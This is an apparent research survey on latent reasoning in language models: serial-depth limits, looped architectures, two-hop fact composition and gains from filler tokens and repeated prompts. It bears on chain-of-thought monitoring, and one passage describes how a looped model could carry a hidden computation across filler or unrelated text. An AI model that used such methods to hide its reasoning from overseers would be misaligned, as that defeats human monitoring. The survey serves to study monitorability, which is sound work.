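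These figures are upper bounds. The researchers found one circuit that does the same computation as each model, but a shallower one may exist. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gets only 1,954 for the smallest Gemma with its own version of the measure. Redwood lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do several of DeepMind's operations, and Redwood's circuit also does some of the arithmetic in parallel. DeepMind's automated calculator gives a higher figure for the same model, 5,728, because it misses some ways to simplify the circuit. Figures for different models are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

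Even an exact figure would not measure what a model has learned to do, because the calculation uses only the architecture. An untrained Gemma with random weights has the same depth, 4,490, as the finished model. Much of that depth is also routine arithmetic, so a depth of 11,662 means far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning. A single layer of the smallest Gemma adds about 170 to the depth, and one hop may take several layers.

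The measure can also mislead when models do long but trivial calculations. Redwood found an unusually high depth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model. Each of its 61 layers does two repeated normalisations, and each of these adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. The normalisations operate on only 16 numbers and use no learned parameters, so they can't contribute much to reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition of depth.

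Both versions depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. Redwood counts tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human text or similar material, and developers did not later turn them into a code for its activations. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. Redwood's definition lets developers calculate depth before they train a model, but low depth doesn't guarantee that people will understand what the model writes.

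### How the ceiling rises

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also derived how depth grows for different designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the size of each vector, T the number of tokens, and T_cot the number of unreadable vectors that replace a written chain of thought. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
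| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | Very small |
| Transformer with recurrent blocks | (L + T) × log D | Grows with the length of the text |
| Continuous latent thought | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) | Grows with the number of latent steps |

In a standard transformer, the logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, and the chain of serial computation ends at each written token. A recurrent block passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so the chain can continue along the text as well as up through the layers. With continuous latent thought, each latent step adds another full pass through the model. If the smallest Gemma took 1,000 latent steps, its maximum depth would be about 4.5 million, nearly 400 times that of the largest Gemma.

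The formula for recurrent blocks overstates the depth of some current designs. Redwood points out that Mamba, a recurrent architecture, usually runs one token at a time, but a parallel calculation gives the same result with only a little extra depth. The same is true of the recurrent layers in Kimi-K3, another Chinese open model, though they add somewhat more depth. A hidden state that passes from token to token therefore doesn't always allow long serial reasoning.

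Within the standard design, the limit on serial computation between written tokens rises slowly. Redwood found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters, the parameters they use for each token. If developers follow the usual advice to increase parameters and training data together, depth grows with about the eighth root of training compute, so ten times the compute gives only about 1.3 times the depth. With compute growing fivefold a year, depth would double every three to four years.

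A new architecture can raise the ceiling much faster than scaling can. Running all of a model's layers twice immediately doubles its depth, which would take years through scaling. Continuous latent thought could raise the ceiling by a factor of hundreds or thousands. If latent reasoning is close to its ceiling, a new architecture is the most plausible way for it to increase suddenly.

A higher limit on serial computation helps only if the model learns to use it, and trained looped models show how far that happens. Capability could still jump even if the limit rises slowly. If today's models use only a small part of their depth, better training could produce a sudden gain without changing the architecture. Someone who tracked only depth would miss such a gain because, as Redwood notes, training a model to do several written steps within one forward pass leaves its measured depth unchanged.

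### Loops that share keys and values

Looping normally multiplies depth by only the number of loops. This limit depends on attention never carrying results from a later stage to an earlier one, which it never does in a standard transformer. A looped model produces new keys and values in every loop, and developers have to decide which loops' keys and values later tokens can read.

Le and colleagues compare two approaches for models that use different numbers of loops on different tokens. Suppose one token stops after two loops and a later token reaches its fourth. The Mixture-of-Recursions design can prevent the later token from reading the earlier one at that point. Huginn, an open looped model, lets the later token read the earlier token's latest available keys and values, which come from the second loop. Reading them doesn't lengthen the serial chain beyond the usual limit, because information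 still moves from an earlier loop to a later one.

The chain could become far longer if an early loop could read the results of a late one. Huginn's developers describe a memory-saving method that allows this by having later loops overwrite the keys and values of earlier ones. Suppose a model runs four loops per token but has room for only two sets of keys and values for each. The third loop overwrites the first set, and the fourth overwrites the second. The next token's first loop can then read the previous token's third-loop results. The model can continue that computation for two more loops and store the result for the token after that.

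Each new token can therefore add two loops to the chain. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain could reach about 2,000 loops, although no single token gets more than four loops. The written tokens would only need to provide positions for the computation, so they could be filler or text about something else. This would invalidate Korbak and colleagues' argument that long serial reasoning must pass through the text. Measuring the computation behind one token would not reveal the chain, because it runs through the whole answer.

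The path exists only when the model processes tokens one after another, as it does when it generates text. When it processes a prompt in parallel, all the tokens run their first loop together, before any third-loop results exist. Transformers usually process tokens in parallel during training too, so a model wouldn't be trained to use the longer chain unless developers trained it one token at a time, which is much slower.

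## Composing facts without written steps

Questions that chain several facts directly test whether models do multi-step work internally. A model may know Tesla's age at death and the name of element 86, yet fail to name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death when it has to answer immediately. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong even though it can answer both single-hop questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that such failures vary a lot between subjects. Models often retrieve the intermediate fact, known as the bridge, but their higher layers don't use it.

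### How shortcuts inflate scores

Shortcuts like the one from Scarlett Johansson to the United States can make a raw score on two-hop questions much too high. To rule them out, Yang and colleagues built a test set called SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". They chose the relations carefully and excluded questions whose two ends might have appeared together in training, as well as questions that a model could guess or answer from a partial match. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

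An average over all questions therefore depends mostly on the mix of bridges. The gap also suggests that models have no general procedure that works equally well on any two facts they know. The gap may exist because many facts in training text start from a country (its capital, language or head of state), while far fewer start from a particular year.

### Invented facts

Researchers can't search most developers' training data, so they can never be sure they have removed every shortcut from questions about the real world. Invented facts avoid this problem. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) first published their experiments with such facts as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and concluded that models fail completely at combining facts learned separately. The later version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, has a milder conclusion because of an experiment in which one of the two facts was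 real.

The researchers made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts, using 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs, for which the models had seen only the single facts.

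All four models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but without a chain of thought they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure loss, the right answers were about as improbable as answers picked at random from the test set, so there was no partial progress that pass-fail scoring could have obscured.

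Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to fix this. The first dealt with where the facts are stored, because a model can use the second fact only if it is stored in later layers than the first. They forced this order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the higher layers on the second. If facts were spread evenly through the layers, though, about half the pairs would already be in the right order by chance, so bad ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50%, not near zero. The second added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge partway through the network. Neither helped, and although the model learned to represent the bridges it had trained on, this did not carry over to new ones.

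Llama 3 8B did better in two easier set-ups, scoring above zero when both facts were in the same training document and when both were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other chains. The same-document result is weaker evidence of composing facts, because the model may simply learn to associate Russ with a city named a few words later.

The clearest success came from joining an invented fact to a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 facts each. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and knew about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, which is far above chance. No web page could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined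 the facts itself. It did so in about three in ten of the cases where it knew both facts.

This establishes the premise in its weakest form, for two hops in a fairly small model.

### Why two known facts may not combine

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge has to serve as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to output "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to look something up with "Hay" as the input. Training doesn't force these two internal representations to match. A written chain of thought solves the problem, because the model outputs the word "Hay" and then reads it back in.

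Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found strong support for this idea. Shi taught altered facts to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could state the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of these two-hop questions correctly. Sometimes they named the country, Japan, instead of its head of state.

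Shi then used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Shi took the activations the original model produces when it reads a sentence such as "This is about Japan" and copied them into the fine-tuned model as it processed the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28% to about 55%. Copying in activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup was therefore mostly intact, but the first produced the country in a form that the second couldn't use.

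Shi also changed the training so that the phrase describing the bridge produces nearly the same activations as the bridge's name. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the two-hop questions without having trained on any. It had answered 54% of the same chains with its original facts.

Accuracy on these questions more than doubled without any change to the model's size or depth. If developers could do the same for everything a model learns in pretraining, latent composition might improve greatly from one model to the next, and measuring serial depth would not detect the improvement. It is far from certain that they could, because Shi trained a separate small set of added weights for each case.

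*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect slower progress. The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, split into two groups. Each person had a friend and an enemy in their own group. The training text gave single facts about everyone, but included two-hop statements, such as when a person's friend was born, only for the first group. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on the rest of that group and all of the second.

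With the best training mix, a GPT-2-style model answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining people in the first group. For the second group, two-hop accuracy never rose above 2%, even when the model answered 97% of the single-hop questions. Models with 354 million and 774 million parameters did no better on this group than one with 124 million. Three-hop accuracy was 1–2% for both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

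The wording of the two-hop statements also mattered. Statements that left out the friend's name raised accuracy to between 54% and 71%, while those that included it barely helped, leaving accuracy at 2%. When the name is in the text, the model can read it and doesn't need to work it out.

The Scala result can be reconciled with this. The fictional programmer had never appeared in any two-hop text either, but Scala probably had. In Karmim and colleagues' second group, neither the person nor the friend had been part of a two-hop statement. Both results make sense if it is the bridge that needs to have appeared in two-hop text, and so does the difference between countries and years in SOCRATES.

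If that is right, latent composition should spread one bridge at a time as models see more text, rather than appear for all facts at once. But Karmim and colleagues' largest model is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might learn a general method that their models could not.

### Longer chains of real facts

A set of questions from January 2026 tests much stronger models on chains of two, three and four hops. Most chains start with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died, or a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. Some give the number directly. The number then leads to another fact, such as the element with that atomic number, the state with that place in the order of joining the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer chains go on to the state's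 flower, motto or number of counties, or to the winner's date of birth. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died.

Several precautions limit false successes. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%, as would always guessing the most common intermediate step. The facts in a chain are largely unrelated, so few web pages are likely to mention both ends. The set also leaves out phrases that work as names, like "the 17th US president".

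Lack of knowledge is not the obstacle either, since Claude Opus 4.5 answers 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it can reason first. In the no-CoT test, a response counts as wrong unless it begins with the correct answer.

| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | 7% |
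| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 34% |

Every model tested was at or near chance on four hops. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested with filler tokens (a count from 1 to 300) after the question. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%.

These scores are high for a kind of question that earlier models rarely answered correctly. Many of the chains use a number as the bridge between facts. The closest equivalent in SOCRATES is questions with a year as the bridge, and the best models of 2024 scored only 5% on those. Scores still depend on which facts are used. On a subset of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

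Accuracy also falls faster with length than independent errors would predict. Gemini answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly, which implies about a 77% chance of success per hop. At that rate, it should have answered 46% of three-hop questions and 36% of four-hop questions, but it answered 34% and almost none. Opus 4 should have answered 17% of three-hop questions but answered 7%. This shortfall is consistent with models running out of layers before the last lookup. Harder facts in the longer chains could explain some of it, but they are probably not the main cause, because Opus 4.5 gets over 95% at every length when it can write out its reasoning.

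### Recall and chaining

Opus 4.5 does much better when the prompt contains the facts. In one test, the prompt had a table for each hop, such as physics Nobel winners by year. With the tables and the question repeated several times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

So the model has enough layers to chain four lookups if each one is a simple search for matching text. Layers throughout the network can read a table in the prompt, but a fact stored in the weights may be available only in layers that have already run by the time the model needs it.

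*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* points out that in the situations that most worry safety researchers, such as a model working out how its developers are testing it, most of the relevant facts may already be in the prompt. If so, a model's score on obscure two-hop trivia would understate how many reasoning steps it can take in those situations without writing them down.

Adding several recalled facts together is easier than chaining them, because the model can look them all up at the same time. A typical problem is to add the age at which Rosalind Franklin died to the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Even with six numbers to add and a typical total of nearly 300, Gemini 3 Pro's answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time.

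In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He set up two questions on Manifold, a prediction market, to test this by 2026. The easier one was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler tokens, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

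Both questions had been on the public web for years, so the models might have memorised the answers. New questions of the same two types are a better test:

| Type of question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Element whose atomic number is such a sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Gao's prediction was therefore wrong for sums, and partly wrong for the harder type. The second row adds only one easy lookup, but the model can't start it until it has the sum. Adding this step cut Gemini's accuracy by more than half and Opus 4.5's by more than nine tenths.

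### Do models work ahead of their own text?

If models could take many steps internally, signs of the final answer might appear in their activations long before the written reasoning reached it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on their test tasks. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from each model's activations at each point in its chain of thought.

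One of their 12 tasks was parity, which asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The models worked through the list in writing. The probes for both models did no better than chance until the models had processed the last digit. Immediately afterwards, the probes were right 94% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model. On a task about finding a path through a network, the probes also couldn't read the answer until about one step before the end.

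On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, by contrast, the probes beat chance within the first few tokens, but they were less accurate than the model was when it answered immediately. Xu and colleagues think this early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a hidden chain of reasoning. They still used it to decide when to skip the chain of thought. Skipping whenever the probe was confident avoided the chain of thought on 16% of common-sense questions and on no parity questions, with almost no loss of accuracy overall.

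This is evidence against long hidden computations in these models, but the probes only measure what a model does by default. A model that is about to write out its steps has little need to do them in advance, even if it could. Xu and colleagues also had the models answer without any chain of thought, and the models scored close to chance on parity and the path task. Limited depth doesn't explain the failure on parity, because a shallow network can count all the digits in parallel. The models apparently never learned to do this, and better training might teach them.

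### A jump or a steep slope

Two-hop accuracy rose from 9.7% with GPT-4 to 31% with Opus 4, released 26 months later, and then to 60% with Gemini 3 Pro after another six months. On a graph of scores by release date, the second rise looks like a jump. At the earlier rate of about 0.8 points a month, accuracy would have reached 60% almost three years after Opus 4, so Gemini 3 Pro was nearly two and a half years ahead of that trend.

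Most of that lead depends on the choice of scale. Two-hop scores should curve upwards even if each hop improves steadily. A logarithmic scale allows for this, and on that scale Gemini 3 Pro was only about nine months early. A nine-month lead would still be large for a language model, but the trend comes from two models and nobody specified it in advance. Those two models and Gemini 3 Pro also come from three different developers, who have not published the models' sizes.

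Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher than Opus 4.5, which came out six months later and was generally the stronger model. A graph of these two alone would suggest that latent reasoning was getting worse. Opus 4.5 is cheaper to use, so it may be a smaller model. If so, scores may correlate more closely with size than with release date.

The Gemini result is also less certain than the others, because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. To work around this, the test started the model's response for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could have gone unreported, which would make the scores too high. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against this, since a model using unreported reasoning should have answered many of them correctly. The questions also come from a few templates, so a model that knows award winners well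 could score much higher.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests smaller models on what may be the simplest possible two-hop question. The model is told the birth years of three people, and that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. It must then give the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. A model would score 50% if it worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest.

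Two-hop reasoning therefore seems to appear late, but only one size scored above the guessing level, which is too few to tell whether the ability began suddenly or rose gradually. *Physics of Language Models* predicts that three-hop reasoning will need even larger runs. It also explains that models that write out their steps could in principle reason twice as far with the same amount of writing if each step covered two hops instead of one.

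OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon broke the four-hop barrier, answering some questions of four or five hops without written steps. Astra was tested on different questions, so its results can't be added directly to the curve from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. Testing Astra and the models released just before it on the January 2026 questions would make it much clearer whether the rise was sudden.

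## Extra computation over meaningless tokens

Gemini 3 Pro did well on two-hop questions partly because filler tokens followed each question. Filler is relevant to sudden jumps in capability because older models gained almost nothing from it, while some newer ones gain a lot.

### How a row of dots can help

Suppose a model must give the value of (12 × 7) − (30 ÷ 5) without writing out any steps, and a few dots follow the question. Its layers can work out that 12 × 7 is 84 at one dot and that 30 ÷ 5 is 6 at another. The model stores keys and values for both dots, so when it processes the last token before the answer, its higher layers can read both results and subtract. The computation can differ between identical dots because it also depends on each dot's position.

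Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the computation at dots placed before the question can't use the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. Accuracy on multiplying four-digit numbers rose from 71.8% to 80.7% when the filler came after the question. When it came before, accuracy was 73.4%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

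### From no benefit to some

In 2023, filler tokens improved language models' scores very little. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with and without them on common question-answering and maths tests. But GPT-4 gained about ten points on the GSM8K word problems, though it showed no clear gain on three other maths tasks.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to use filler tokens such as dots. They trained a tiny four-layer, 34-million-parameter model to check whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of ten. For example, 15, 75 and 20 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. On lists of 12 numbers, the model scored 100% with dots. Without dots it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

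Like the search for three people who all know each other, this problem splits into independent checks. One layer can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, and the next can check whether any third number completes the triple.

But the model learned this only when half of its training examples wrote out the sums of all the pairs in the same parallel form. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Training on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. Most reasoning in ordinary text has dependent steps like these, so it was unclear whether large models would ever learn from it to use filler.

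### Repeating the problem

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions, with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99, and on 907 fairly easy competition problems, such as how many ways an octopus's eight tentacles can be handcuffed together in pairs. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to answer immediately with a number. Greenblatt gave them extra positions either by adding a count after the problem or by repeating the problem several times. Repeats aren't meaningless, but they add no information.

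Opus 4.5 solved 46.2% of the arithmetic problems when the prompt contained one copy of the problem, 55.1% with two copies and 60.4% with ten. Forty copies helped no more than ten. Counting to 100 produced nearly the same gain. On the competition problems, repetition and counting each raised the score from 45% to 51%.

Arithmetic like this is fairly serial, since the outer operations need the results of the inner ones. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that the success of filler is evidence against long hidden reasoning, because filler adds no depth. But Greenblatt notes that filler can still help with serial problems. If a multiplication normally takes five layers but takes three when the model spreads it over many positions, the model can use the other two layers for the next operation.

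The gain came from the filler tokens and not from how the prompt described them. Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems by changing the prompt's wording, since a longer prompt might also help by signalling that the answer matters and so making the model take more care. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% when told, as usual, that the numbers gave it extra space to process the problem, and also 51.1% when told they were distractors. With no explanation it scored 50.4%. When told to expect filler that wasn't included, it scored 45.8%, almost the same as with an ordinary prompt.

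Other models differed greatly in how much they gained from repeats on arithmetic:

| Model | Problem shown once | Problem shown ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% |
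| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |

### Is there a threshold?

Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of capability, after which the gain is roughly constant. The ability to use filler seems to improve more smoothly, until filler gives the same gain as repeats.

The arithmetic scores fit a threshold well. All seven models that started at 25% or higher gained at least 5.9 points from repeats, while none of the ten that started below 17% changed by more than 2.2 points. However, no model started between 17% and 25%, so the change across that gap could be abrupt or gradual. Measured in percentage points, the gains above the threshold also vary on this test, from 5.9 to 17.1.

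Under simple assumptions, GPT-4.1's low score would not have hidden a gain like Opus 4.5's, although low scores could in principle hide a gain. With six operations per problem and independent errors, Opus 4.5's improvement corresponds to a rise from 88% to 92% accuracy per operation. The same four-point rise would take GPT-4.1 from about 74% to 78% per operation, and raise its score from 16% to about 22%. The test could detect a change of around two points, but GPT-4.1's score fell slightly.

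Some of the expressions are much easier than others, such as those that multiply by zero. If a weak model's 16% consists mostly of easy cases, it may be so far from solving the rest that a little extra computation doesn't help. In that case, it might still use extra positions well on a different task.

Filler didn't clearly help DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, on Greenblatt's arithmetic, but it did help on other tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave the model short chains of equations, in which each quantity depends on the previous one. Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. The model also gained 18 points on adding a given number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death. Kimi K2, another Chinese open model, rose from 18% to 36% on the equations, so a low starting score doesn't rule out a large gain. Qwen 3 480B gained four points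 on one task and nothing on addition, so the ability isn't universal among large open models.

The results on competition problems also don't fit a single threshold for all models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both initially solved 20.9% of the problems. With five copies of each problem, Sonnet 3.5 rose to 26.1%, while GPT-5.1 fell to 20.3%. DeepSeek V3 started higher than both, at 28.2%, and showed no clear gain. Qwen3-235B gained four points on these problems but nothing on arithmetic. The ability to benefit from extra tokens depends on the task and on how the developer trained the model, as well as on general capability.

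Repeats may also help because every word in a second copy can draw on the whole problem, while the early words in the first copy are processed without access to what comes later. This benefit has little to do with hidden steps. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models and found that repeating the prompt helped significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never hurt significantly. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, none of which clearly gained from repeats on Greenblatt's problems. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length didn't help.

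The largest gains came on tasks where reading order matters most. When asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two, because the question comes before the second copy of the list. Leviathan and colleagues didn't force models to begin with the answer, but the outputs didn't get longer, so extra written steps are an unlikely explanation. If GPT-4o can use repeats to find a name but not to do arithmetic, the arithmetic threshold isn't the point at which models learn to use repeats in general.

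Even very small models can gain from filler on some tests. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The smallest gained the most, up to 12.4 points. That figure is the best result among many kinds and amounts of filler, so it probably overstates the typical gain. Multiple-choice scores can also rise because a model handles the format better. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if filler helped only above some large model size.

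### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 13 recent models with 17 kinds of filler, including counting, digits of pi, animal names and random tokens. They measured gains of up to 13 points. The table shows some of their results on arithmetic modelled on Greenblatt's and on four-digit multiplication, using a count from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
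|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5%, 40.2% | 61.0%, 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2 started above Sonnet 4.5 on arithmetic but gained nothing from filler, so a starting score above 25% isn't enough for a model to benefit from it. Such a score may still be enough for a model to benefit from repeats, which Baherwani and colleagues didn't test. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gained nothing on arithmetic but nearly six points on multiplication.

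The study's largest apparent gain is misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic with filler, but the researchers discarded about 90% of its responses with filler because they contained written reasoning, which probably left only the easiest problems. With Opus 4.5, the researchers could prevent written reasoning by starting the answer themselves, and this cut its score with filler from 67% to 57%. This isn't possible with Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's models.

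The same limitation affects a much larger difference between two models. Without filler, GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic, while GPT-5.2 scored 23.2%. If no-CoT ability really rose that much, the increase would be far larger than any gain from filler. But the researchers could only request that the service switch reasoning off and couldn't force the answer to come first, so the 99.8% score is weak evidence until someone repeats the test under tighter control.

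The kind of filler also mattered, and differently for each model. Almost every kind helped Opus 4.5 to some extent, counting most of all, but counting did nothing for Qwen3-235B in the same set-up. Animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. Gemini 3 Pro had a milder problem of this kind in Greenblatt's arithmetic test, where filler lowered its score from 53% to 32%, although repeats raised it to 68%. A model's score with filler therefore reflects both the benefit of extra computation and the disruption from strange text.

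### Does the filler do the work?

To find out what happens at the filler positions, Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B as it counted the variables in a piece of code. Filler made of animal names helped a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. They replaced the activations at all the Fibonacci positions with those from a run with animal names, a technique called activation patching, at one of the model's 94 layers at a time.

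Copying activations at any tested layer up to layer 30 recovered over 90% of the difference between the two kinds of filler. This is almost guaranteed at the first layer, because replacing the activations there amounts to replacing the words. The decline at later layers is more informative. Copying at layer 50 recovered about half of the difference, and copying at layer 70 or later recovered none, apparently because the rest of the network has finished using the filler's activations by then. At layer 75, a probe also predicted the right answer from the filler's activations 70% of the time with animal names, compared with 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler.

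Another experiment counts against the idea that filler helps by letting the model do more computation on the problem. On multiplication without solved examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. Those positions couldn't compute anything about the question, so the gain must have come from something else, such as a change in the answer's position or in how the model spreads its attention.

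This shows that a gain from filler isn't proof of latent reasoning, but the larger gains may have a different cause. The gain here was under four points, in a model that rarely benefits from filler. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the masking test on Opus 4.5. Filler placed before the question also shifts the answer's position, but it gave that model no real benefit. In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results at the filler positions and showed that the answer partly depends on them. Filler probably helps in more than one way, and how much each contributes differs between models.

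Filler tokens can also help a model with a second task. Baherwani and colleagues instructed Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two four-digit numbers was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products to which it replied "N/A" from 33.5% to 44.5%, without reducing its accuracy on the other multiplications. This condition is easy to check, since a product is odd only if both numbers are odd. On two harder conditions, filler made no significant difference.

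### Attempts to train the ability

If developers could easily teach a model to use filler, the ability might appear suddenly in a new release. Attempts so far have mostly failed. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and let it choose its own filler. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler and got much better at multiplication, but it no longer needed the filler. After training, it scored 73.6% on 10,000 problems with filler and 73.2% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

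They also fine-tuned the model to imitate filler that Opus 4.5 had written. The model learned to produce the filler but not to benefit from it, which makes sense because the tokens contain no information about the computation Opus 4.5 did while writing them. *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens* describes a similar failure with four open models. The experiment duplicated each token of ordinary text and fine-tuned the models to use the extra positions to predict the next real token. Predictions rarely improved, apart from a marginal gain in a DeepSeek model.

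These failures came after fairly short training on models that had shown little sign of the ability. It may instead come from pretraining. Jang and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on science questions. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its score. The score with filler caught up with the ordinary score and slightly passed it only in the middle to late part of the final stage. After further training to follow instructions, it stayed about one point ahead. The benefit appeared late, but a one-point lead in a single training run is too small to show whether it began suddenly or gradually.

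### How strong the case for a jump is

The arithmetic results with repeated problems are the strongest evidence so far for a jump across models. They cover 17 models on the same test, whereas the rise in two-hop scores rested mainly on three. They also include two successive OpenAI models on either side of the apparent threshold. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.1 by 9 points with one copy of each problem and by 20 points with ten copies. If a new model can suddenly use extra positions, its lead over the previous model can look twice as large under one prompt as under another.

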